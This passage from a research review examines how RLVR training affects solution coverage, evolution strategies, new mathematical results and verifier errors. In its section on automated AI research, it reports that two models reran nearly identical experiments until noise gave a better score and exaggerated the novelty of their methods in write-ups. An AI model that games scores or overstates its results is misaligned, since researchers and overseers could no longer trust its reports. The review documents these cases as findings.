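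Some of these changes are sampling noise. One correct answer to a problem in one set of 256 attempts and none in the other is weak evidence that the model changed, because a single success is equally likely to fall in either set if the model is the same. Five successes would all fall in a given set by chance only about 3% of the time.

| Correct answers in the set where the model solved the problem | Problems gained | Problems lost |
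|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

The objection is logically sound, since a net loss does not rule out gains. But the ratio of losses to gains rises as the standard of evidence gets stricter, from 4 to 1 in the first row to more than 10 to 1 in the last. More problems became solvable for a while, with 70 of the 265 solved at epoch 2 and 134 solved at one or more of the six checkpoints tested. Most of those early gains were single successes, so they may have been partly luck. The counts come from a single training run of one model.

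### Trained models stop starting some solutions

A policy can fail to produce a solution because it never starts it, or because it starts it and then makes a mistake. Zhou and Li (2026) separated these two causes in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution to a puzzle, so they could also count the solutions that a policy never found.

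Solutions were grouped by their first number and operation. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 open with "4 ×". The probability of solving a puzzle through a given opening is the probability of choosing that opening times the probability of completing a valid solution from it.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, over the course of training. The last column gives the share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples, averaged across puzzles.

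| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The untrained model almost never used the required format, and coverage rose as early training taught it to. Coverage in this run fell after step 50, but the final policy still solved more puzzles within 256 attempts than the untrained model did.

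On 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of valid solutions it found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. Pass@320 is 100% for these puzzles at both checkpoints, so the usual measure would not show that loss.

Zhou and Li next gave the final policy an opening to complete, such as "Let me try: 4 *". It completed a solution from the chosen group 21.2% of the time with this help and 1.8% without it. The step-50 policy, given the same help, did so 11.3% of the time. The final policy had therefore become better at completing these solutions, even though it now rarely started them on its own. When given 28 openings that appeared at step 50 but never in 320 samples per puzzle at step 275, it completed a solution 52.9% of the time.

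The model's token probabilities show the same pattern. Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by a program and measured how training changed the probability of each token. Tokens up to the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, and later tokens only about 1.3 times. Asking the final policy to use a different method raised the share of solutions it found only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Blending some of its later layers with the step-50 parameters raised the share to 15.2% without lowering accuracy.

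A similar change shows up on ordinary mathematics problems, which have no complete list of solutions. One school problem asks how many cookies a man baked last year, given how many he has now. Of a 7-billion-parameter base model's 59 correct answers, 10 worked backward from the current number. After RLVR, none of 64 answers did, and 53 set up the same equation. When Zhou and Li gave a trained model first steps that only its base model had found, the trained model reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on grade-school problems and 71.3% on competition problems. The lower figure suggests that on longer problems the trained model also fails more often after the first step.

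Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, attribute the loss of coverage to the training data. Worked solutions sometimes take one of several workable paths without explaining why. A model trained on them can learn to choose a path from irrelevant cues and become overconfident in it. In a synthetic task, they removed these unexplained choices by presenting each solution in reverse, and compared models trained on the two versions. The opening of a Countdown solution is such a choice, so the two explanations are compatible. The data may create an arbitrary preference that reinforcement then amplifies. Zhou and Li also found that supervised fine-tuning retained more solutions when the examples showed several per puzzle. The share of solutions found rose from 47.1% with one example solution per puzzle to 76.6% with eight.

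Models also lose solutions on tasks other than arithmetic. *EliteReplay* (2026) trained models on BIRD and Spider, two benchmarks for writing database queries, and counted how many of the base model's correct strategies survived. Standard methods kept 30% to 39% of them, and the losses affected nearly every common strategy.

### When accuracy collapses too

A model that loses strategies may eventually become less accurate on a single attempt. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026), models from the Qwen and Phi families first improved under RLVR and then abruptly lost much of their accuracy. This happened with three RLVR algorithms, and with GRPO under either of two penalties for moving away from the reference policy.

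Huang and colleagues define two rollouts as belonging to the same strategy if reinforcing one also makes the other more likely, and if updates on other rollouts affect both in nearly the same way. In their tests, solutions that used the same recognisable method were much more strongly linked in this sense than solutions that used different methods.

They then prove that, as long as accuracy stays between 0 and 100% and the learning rate and answer length meet certain conditions, training concentrates nearly all probability on a single strategy per problem. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy, and that this number grows with accuracy. They conclude that training eventually removes strategies the model needs, and accuracy collapses.

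The first theorem agrees with the feedback described earlier, in which common answers gain because the policy samples them more often. The step from concentration to collapse is less convincing. A policy could know one correct method for each problem and never make a mistake, so concentration alone isn't enough to cause failure. The second theorem also relies on other assumptions, such as that different problems rarely share an answer. GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, breaks this assumption, and Huang and colleagues report that accuracy need not collapse there. Accuracy also didn't collapse in the 20-epoch run by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, where pass@1 levelled off while coverage fell.

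An experiment that preserved strategies gives better evidence that they matter. Huang and colleagues suggested four methods for each training problem and penalised the policy if some methods gained probability faster than others. Qwen3-4B trained this way reached 56.7% accuracy on a 2026 competition, compared with 43.3% for the best standard training method. The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement, so the penalty seems to have been essential.

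### The same reward with a different kind of update

If rewarding correct answers necessarily reduced coverage, any method that optimised the same reward would have the same problem. Evolution strategies are a useful test because they use the reward differently. GRPO makes the tokens of successful rollouts more likely. An evolution strategy instead makes N copies of the model, adds random noise εᵢ to the parameters of each, and has every copy answer the training problems. It then moves the original parameters θ toward the noise that worked best:

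θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ

where zᵢ is copy i's reward relative to the other copies and α sets the size of the step. The method never directly reinforces a particular sequence of words. It also favours parameters that still work after a random disturbance, which may make it less likely to settle on one precise way of answering.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, evolution strategies usually matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and outperformed it with more. On three harder benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 52 problems and lost 106 relative to the starting model when trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 84 gained and 24 lost when trained with an evolution strategy. On more than a quarter of the problems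 lost after reinforcement learning, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time.

Hayes and colleagues work at a company laboratory that develops evolution strategies. Their comparisons on harder mathematics used models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, so differences in training recipe could account for part of the gap. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave evolution strategies and reinforcement learning the same amount of computation. The table shows average pass@1 followed by pass@32, in percent. The first three models were trained on grade-school mathematics and tested on six varied tasks. The last was trained on harder mathematics and tested on four mathematics tests.

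| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO was better at one attempt for every model, and the evolution strategy was better at 32, though mostly by small margins. A method that improves pass@1 less may also preserve coverage because it changes the model's behaviour less, so a fair comparison would match the methods on pass@1. Ba and colleagues came close to this by running an evolution strategy and then GRPO. On the harder mathematics, this combination reached 52.3% at one attempt and 79.2% at 32, nearly matching GRPO at one attempt and beating it at 32. For the Llama model, however,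 it had lower pass@32 than GRPO alone. The choice of update affects how much coverage the model keeps, but neither study shows that evolution strategies entirely avoid the trade-off between pass@1 and coverage.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

One objection to all these results is that pass@k counts lucky guesses, and a less certain model makes a wider range of guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, pure guessing succeeds at least once in 32 attempts 99.99% of the time. Ba and colleagues averaged results over six tasks for their first three models, and two of those tasks, GPQA and a commonsense quiz, are multiple choice. Leaving both out does not change the order at 32 attempts for any of the three models, with the evolution strategy first, the starting model second and GRPO third.

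Guessing is much harder when the answer can be any number or expression. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On harder problems from a competition, the starting model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the starting model did not rely on guesses noticeably more than the trained one. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program can rarely pass a full set of tests by luck. In Countdown, the verifier checks the whole expression, not just the final number.

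The measured gain from RLVR also depends on how answers are scored. Yuan, Chen and colleagues accepted an answer if any result the model had marked as final was correct, which raised the starting model's scores on every benchmark. Under a stricter rule, some correct mathematics would fail because of its format, so part of the apparent gain from RLVR would come from better formatting. A looser rule, however, can give a model credit for offering several results.

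Few people draw 256 answers to a question, and someone who wants only one should nearly always prefer the trained model. In the overtraining study, GRPO raised the share of a 500-problem mathematics set solved in one attempt from 64.5% to 77.5%. With eight attempts, however, the starting model solved more than the trained one, 88.2% against 86.6%. Systems that can check answers automatically may make far more than eight attempts. Hayes and colleagues cite an OpenAI model's disproof of an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, which involved searching through many candidate proofs.

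Solving fewer problems over many attempts can matter even without a way to check answers. Hayes and colleagues sampled repeatedly from each model and took its most frequent answer. As the number of samples grew, the model trained with the evolution strategy overtook the one trained with reinforcement learning. On two of three benchmarks, the model trained with reinforcement learning did worse than its starting model.

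The hardest objection to answer is that these models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly from the Qwen family. Llama and Phi models show some of the same effects, but several results suggest that coverage need not fall. Zhou and Li tested Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, and pass@64 hardly changed after RLVR, although the models' first calculations became much less varied. RLVR raised Olmo 3's pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In Ba and colleagues' harder mathematics training, GRPO also slightly raised pass@32 for a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Both of these models had learned from long worked solutions before RLVR, which may have given RLVR more correct approaches to reinforce. The tests stopped at 64 attempts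 for Olmo 3 and 32 for the other model, so the starting models might still have overtaken the trained ones at 256.

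## Whether trained models still find new answers

A model can still find new answers after its answers become less varied. For example, it might give the same proof of an open conjecture every time, and that proof would still be new. Varied answers can also all be known already, as when a model gives twenty different textbook proofs of a theorem.

An answer is new to a model if the starting model would not produce it within a stated number of attempts, and new to the world if nobody has found it before. The answer to a school exercise can be new to a small model even though people have known it for centuries. An answer can also be new to the world but not to the model. For example, a starting model might already prove an open conjecture once in a thousand attempts. If the trained model then proved it, the proof would be new to the world, but training would only have made it more frequent.

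### The argument from sampling

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR can rarely add answers that are new to the model. Training reinforces only answers that the policy samples. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so it almost never samples answers that are very rare in that model. Those answers get no reinforcement and stay rare.

The strict version of the claim that training finds no new answers is a theorem. If the starting model gives a correct answer with probability exactly zero, training on the policy's own rollouts cannot raise that probability. The trained model therefore cannot overtake the starting model's pass@k as k grows without limit. But language models compute probabilities by exponentiating, which never gives exactly zero, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Every proof anyone could write down therefore has some probability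 under the starting model. With unlimited attempts that model would solve every problem, so the theorem only limits the trained model's pass@k to at most 100%.

They therefore replace zero with a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, and prove a bound for answers that start below it. In the notation used here for the KL penalty, the bound is

new probability ≤ γ + (1 − γ) · exp(1/β) · (τ + √(2δ))

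where γ is the share of probability that the developer deliberately spends on exploration, τ is a cut-off for rare answers and δ limits the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Wu and colleagues conclude that rare answers stay negligible unless γ or τ is large. The bound is too loose to support this. Once δ reaches 0.5, the square root alone equals 1, and no probability can exceed 1 anyway. Even the filtered model in the earlier example with answers A and B had a divergence of 1.14. How far training can raise a rare answer is therefore a question for experiments.

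### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions with a version trained further by ProRL, a long RLVR recipe designed to sustain exploration. A problem counts as lost if only the starting model solved it at least once, and as gained if only the ProRL model did. The table shows their total counts for six mathematics benchmarks and for five others covering science, factual questions, logic, language and code.

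| Benchmarks | Attempts per problem | Solved by both | Lost | Gained | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8,192 | 1,349 | 59 | 3 | 136 |
| Other | 2,048 | 854 | 76 | 23 | 450 |

In mathematics, losses outnumber gains by about 20 to 1, but the starting model already solved 1,408 of the 1,547 problems, which left few to gain. After training, the model no longer solved 4.2% of those 1,408 and newly solved 2.2% of the remaining 139. On the other benchmarks, the figures are 8.2% and 4.9%. Training thus lost solvable problems at roughly twice the rate at which it gained unsolved ones, a much smaller imbalance than in the raw counts. The overtraining study by Yuan, Chen and colleagues also found more losses than gains.

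The opposite happened on some puzzles in Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks. The trained model solved nearly every instance of a few kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring graphs with 20 points, while the starting model struggled with these even with thousands of attempts. Wu and colleagues cite an explanation from ProRL's developers, who think earlier studies concentrated on subjects such as mathematics, where the starting models were already so heavily trained that little was left to add.

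Wu and colleagues say that the solutions gained in mathematics are not truly beyond the starting model, because training amplified them from rare regions of that model. By that standard, nothing could be new to a language model, because every text has some probability. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in ten, the answer becomes available for the first time to someone who can make only a hundred attempts.

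They also report that the entropy of final answers fell in every trained model, from 1.30 to 0.66 on average for the ProRL model, even though its token entropy rose. This is weak evidence that the models lost ideas, because when a problem has one correct answer, a model that is always right has zero answer entropy however many methods it uses. Their theorem that RLVR can only lower entropy is also false as stated. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and ten correct answers 1% of the time each, removing the wrong answer raises the entropy from 0.8 to 3.3 bits.

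### How rare answers can become common

The argument from sampling treats each answer separately, but other problems may need some of the same steps as a long answer. Suppose a proof has five steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.1. The model then produces the whole proof with probability 1 in 100,000, and about one in 6,250 groups of 16 rollouts contains it. If training on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 0.5, the proof's probability becomes 1 in 32, and about 40% of groups contain it. Training can then reinforce the proof directly, although the starting model almost never produced it.

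Shared steps can also work against a rare answer. Zhou and Li found that training on Countdown puzzles made the openings of valid solutions about 90 times less likely on average. If the first of the five steps became 90 times less likely while the other four rose to 0.5, the proof's probability would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 14,000, but the policy would still almost never sample it.

Developers train on many problems at once, which also matters. Suppose the starting model solves each of 10,000 problems once in 10,000 attempts. If training visits each problem ten times with 16 rollouts per visit, any one problem has only a 1.6% chance of being solved. But about 160 correct rollouts should turn up across the whole set, and GRPO strongly reinforces a correct rollout when it is the only one in its group. If the problems depend on a common skill, those successes can make all of them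 easier, but if each needs its own trick, nearly all of them remain too hard for the model.

Search can find a rare answer without further training. An answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 appears within 8,192 attempts about 8% of the time, and within a million attempts almost always. The searcher needs a way to recognise the answer, such as a proof checker in mathematics. Developers can also add the answer to the training data, so a later model can learn it by imitation without having to sample it first.

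This gives reason to reject the claim that a verifier-trained model cannot discover new answers, but it does not guarantee that one will. Whether existing systems do is still an open question.

### New mathematics in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributes them to an "internal frontier model". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Of the 372 problems, it fully solved 63% and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a proof checker.

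One of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrow part of the region where zeros could lie. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, and people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

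Nobody had found these answers before, and few are of a kind that a blind search might find. Only 21% of OpenAI's results are counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single object. Most of the rest prove or disprove general statements by argument.

Many of the arguments combine existing ideas. The manuscript on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques, borrowed from dynamical systems, in the solutions to two very different problems, and called both solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the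 papers could use them for many other things. If a new combination of known steps can settle a famous problem, a policy can find something new using only steps already in the starting model's repertoire.

The results took a moderate amount of search. OpenAI said that most came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech and colleagues estimate an average of roughly 1 to 20 million tokens per result, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. The theorem about the zeta function did not come from this standard procedure and probably took far more search.

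A single agent can still search widely. If trying one approach takes 5,000 tokens, a budget of 1 to 20 million tokens allows 200 to 4,000 of them, and each can build on earlier failures. Pass@k is calculated from independent attempts, so it does not capture this kind of search. A policy that looks narrow across 256 separate short answers might still try many ideas within one long answer.

These discoveries refute the prediction that systems of this generation can only repeat known results, but it is unclear from them what training with a verifier contributed. OpenAI has published little about how it trained the model, and it released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. More training data, more parameters, longer reasoning or better tools could each explain much of the success. The starting model might also have found some of the same proofs, given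 enough attempts and a proof checker.

To isolate the verifier's effect, a developer would have to test the model before and after RLVR on the same open problems, with the same tools and amount of computation. Either version might solve more of them. RLVR might have made the discoveries possible by teaching the model to sustain a long argument, but it might also have removed approaches that would have solved some of the other 3,600 problems.

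### Weaker results in machine-learning research

Models have done much worse when they had to invent training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and asked them to develop a new way to train a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

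GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and both exaggerated how new their methods were in their write-ups.

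The test does not show whether models lack new ideas or struggle to carry them out. Epoch AI also tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and separately gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None matched the original score. A model that cannot reproduce a method from a written description might also fail to get a good result from an idea of its own. The test also covers only one human innovation, so it cannot show how often models would match a typical one.

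Models had partial success on a broader and more recent benchmark, described in *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, December 2026). Its 45 tasks come from ten areas of AI research, and each requires a model to improve on a working baseline. The strongest of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. The best possible score may be an unattainable one, such as 100% accuracy, so the 29.7% is not comparable with Epoch AI's 15%. A model can also improve on a baseline with a well-known technique, so the benchmark tests research skill more than novelty.

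In a test of autonomous research by Prime Intellect, an AI company, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and every ingredient that worked resembled one in the literature. By this standard, a training method that combines familiar techniques may count only as a variation. Mathematicians are less strict about proofs, and count one that uses only familiar techniques as new if the theorem had not been proved before.

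A model also gets very different feedback in the two fields. Checking a proof in Lean takes little compute and gives a definite result, while a training experiment needs expensive hardware and returns a noisy score. This may explain part of the difference in results, as may the use of a different, unreleased model for the mathematics. So neither the poor results in machine learning nor the good results in mathematics are much evidence about the effect of RLVR.

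### When models write their own training problems

A model can learn new methods only if its training problems require them. Writing problems by hand is slow, so some developers have a model write them. In R-Zero, for example, one copy of the model writes problems and another copy, the solver, answers each one several times. The most frequent answer serves as the answer key, so the solver is trained on a self-confidence reward. The problem writer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match the most frequent one, since such problems are neither too easy nor too hard.

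This reward favours any kind of problem that reliably produces the right level of disagreement, even if the writer has used it hundreds of times. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares only the wording of problems within the current batch. A problem that reuses a template with different numbers, or repeats a problem from an earlier round, can escape the penalty.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured how widely three problem writers spread their questions across 128 clusters, which were derived from about 12,500 existing competition problems. The table shows the results, with the effective number of clusters computed from the entropy of the clusters' shares of the questions.

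| Problem writer | Clusters used | Effective number | Share in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 31 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 13 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 56 | 42.4% |

R-Zero placed 951 questions in a single cluster, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of them asked for the smallest number n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

Prism is Mishra's remedy. It gives a bonus to problems from clusters that the writer has seldom used:

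reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 · exp(−n / n̄))

Here n is a running count of questions in the problem's cluster and n̄ is the average count over all clusters. The difficulty score is 1 when 75% of the solver's answers agree, and 0 when fewer than 50% or more than 90% do. A problem with a difficulty score of 1 earns 6 in an unused cluster, about 2.8 in an average one and close to 1 in a heavily used one. Because the two parts are multiplied, even an unusual problem earns nothing if its difficulty score is 0.

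Solvers trained on Prism's problems did somewhat better than those trained with R-Zero. Accuracy was 81.0% rather than 79.6% on a set of 500 competition problems, a difference of seven problems, and 56.6% rather than 52.9% on Minerva, a difference of ten. The gain on the 500 problems depended on the size of the bonus, since replacing the 5 in the formula with 1 or 8 gave lower accuracy than R-Zero. All of these experiments used one model with 4 billion parameters.

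*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) followed the same kind of training for longer. It used GPT-4o to check whether each new question was equivalent to one of the three most similar earlier questions. Under R-Zero, the share of such repeats rose from 71% to 84%. The solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6.

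Their alternative keeps a record of all earlier problems and penalises new ones that resemble them. It first translates each problem into a short program that would solve it, with variables in place of concrete objects, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits looks much like one about cars and wheels. Repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the solver improved in all five rounds, reaching a score of 52.6. Removing the penalty for similarity to earlier rounds lowered the final score to 49.9, which suggests that repetition holds the solver back. Repetition may not explain all of R-Zero's decline, because a solver that learns from its own majority answers can also learn its own mistakes.

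More than half of the questions were still repeats under the better method, and a method can widen coverage without producing new kinds of problem. Prism's clusters come from existing competition problems and stay fixed throughout training, so a new kind of problem would go into the nearest existing cluster. If that cluster was already full, the problem would earn hardly any bonus.

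## Hard problems and correct answers the verifier doubts

A trained model can seem to avoid hard problems for four different reasons. It may never have solved such a problem in training, so nothing reinforced a solution. It may have solved one, but the verifier rejected the correct answer. It may answer an easier or vaguer question than the one asked. Or it may say that it doesn't know, which is the right response, and needs no fix, when its answer would only be a guess. More rollouts can help if the model never solved such problems, and a better verifier can help if correct answers were rejected, but neither necessarily stops a model from answering an easier question.

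### Hard prompts that produce no update

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of 16 contains both successes and failures, as GRPO needs for an update, with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the share of its groups of sampled answers that produce an update is 56% when p is 5%, 15% when p is 1%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. The share is also only 15% when p is 99%, so very easy problems produce few updates too. The missing updates matter more on hard problems, because the policy has already learned the easy ones.

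Gupta and Joshi cite a further bias, in which GRPO underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a correct rollout's true advantage over the policy's average is 0.99. But any group of 16 that contains a correct rollout has a mean reward of at least 1/16, so GRPO's estimate is at most 0.94. If the policy solves a problem 99% of the time, a correct rollout's true advantage is only 0.01, but GRPO's estimate is at least 0.06 in any group that produces an update, because such a group contains at least one wrong rollout.

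A hard problem that produced no updates would stay as hard as before if nothing else affected it. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, argue that training on other problems makes it harder. They write the effect of one small update as

change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · K · A

The update trains on answer y to problem x, with advantage A and learning rate η. The left side is the update's effect on answer y′ to another problem x′. K is the dot product of the two answers' gradients, so it is positive if the parameter changes that favour one answer also favour the other. If K is negative, reinforcing a correct y makes y′ less likely. This is called negative interference when y′ is also correct.

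Researchers trained two Qwen models and a Llama model, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They sampled four answers per training problem from the starting model and tracked how updates changed the probability of the correct ones. As training continued, the updates lowered that probability more and more. Pass@1 rose steadily, but after about 300 steps pass@256 fell below the starting model's.

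Nguyen, La and colleagues call the result "winner-take-all". Most successful rollouts come from problems the starting model was already likely to solve, so the model improves on those. Problems it was unlikely to solve produce few successful rollouts, and interference from training on the other problems makes their correct solutions rarer still. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model got worse mainly on those whose correct solutions had a low probability at the start.

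In their clearest example, the Qwen models sometimes solve a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, so the policy gradually stopped writing code. Code had worked better on Minerva, the set of university-level problems, and performance dropped on the problems that suited code. The policy had lost the method those problems needed, rather than learning to avoid them.

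The evidence that interference causes the loss of coverage is weaker. Across pairs of checkpoints, pass@128 tended to fall more when the probability of old correct answers fell more. But both tend to fall during training, so pairs further apart could show larger falls in both even if neither caused the other. An old answer can also become less likely just because the policy now words the same solution differently.

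Their proposed remedy, SELF, partly tests this. It trains only on problems where the policy's greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at every step, is wrong, and it replaces the usual KL penalty with forward KL. GRPO reduced the share of problems solved over many attempts in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was for Llama on a 2025 competition, from 48.2% to 25.3%. SELF solved more than GRPO in all 12 and more than the starting model in 9. Its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's in 7 of the 12, by about two points at most. These results agree with the earlier finding that training only on unsolved problems raises pass@256, but they do not show how much the choice of problems contributed, because SELF also changes the KL penalty. SELF still requires the policy to succeed occasionally.

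### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

When the policy does solve a hard problem, the verifier has to recognise the solution. In *Variation in Verification* (ICLR 2026), Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models do this without an answer key. They used 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Fifteen models, including GPT-4o, each answered every problem 64 times and then judged samples of one another's answers. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the models.

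Verifiers accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder, in every subject and model family. How often they rejected wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty. The pattern for correct answers also held for two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, and for a model with 235 billion parameters.

Gupta and Joshi give the false-negative rate in *Variation in Verification* as 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. Neither number appears in that paper's text. They probably come from a chart of GPT-4o's verdicts, in which case they describe only one of the 15 verifiers.

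The paper's main explanation is that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares results. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match again. The answer is 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob can choose from are the colour Alice moved. GPT-4o stated that two of the six choices worked, but then required one specific ball, got 1/5 and rejected the correct answer. Only 7.5% of the models' attempts at this problem had succeeded.

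On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false negatives contained a solving mistake of this kind, which leaves most of them unexplained. Some may not be errors, because the study counts an answer as correct whenever its final result matches the key. Random guessing gets a three-option question right a third of the time, and a verifier can reasonably reject the confused reasoning behind a lucky answer. Lucky answers probably make up a larger share of correct answers on hard problems. Luck should matter much less in mathematics, where answers are open-ended, but the trend was the same there.

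A verifier that solves the question itself and accepts only matching answers can be worse than useless. If it always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones. The share of the reward signal that survives is then J = 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training on its verdicts would teach the policy to answer wrongly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found accuracy below chance on their hardest reasoning questions, some of which had three options.

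*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds the opposite tendency, with models more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones. The two results are compatible because a verifier can be too lenient on average and still reject many correct answers to the hardest problems. Most verifiers in *Variation in Verification* also accepted over 70% of correct answers in the comparison across answering models.

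*Variation in Verification* did not train any policy, so the effect of wrong rejections on training has to be inferred. Suppose a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, and the verifier rejects 49% of its correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. The share of groups of 16 with at least one reward then falls from 56% to 34%, so more prompts give no training signal. A rejected correct answer loses probability only if the verifier accepts another rollout in its group, right or wrong. Otherwise all 16 rewards are zero and the answer loses nothing.

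In ordinary RLVR the verifier has an answer key and need not solve the problem, but it can still reject correct answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a large mathematics dataset. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and that most of these were rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. The abstract of *TinyV* gives the figure as a share of all the model's answers, which would be a much higher error rate. A model trained with the wrongful rejections corrected scored 54.5, compared with 51.8 without the correction.

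That difference is direct evidence that false negatives harm training, but not that they do the most harm on hard problems. When a verifier uses an answer key, whether it accepts a correct answer may depend more on the answer's form than on the problem's difficulty. Rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science, where a correct answer can take many more forms.

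### When the policy can choose what to claim

Suppose a policy can make either a hard claim that is right half the time or an easy one that is right 90% of the time. A perfect verifier would give them average rewards of 0.5 and 0.9. With false-negative rates of 49.0% and 0.6%, the rewards from correct answers fall to about 0.26 (0.5 × 0.51) for the hard claim and 0.89 (0.9 × 0.994) for the easy one. The easy claim's average reward goes from 1.8 times the hard claim's to 3.5 times. If the verifier also accepts some wrong answers, the gap narrows a little, because the hard claim is wrong more often.

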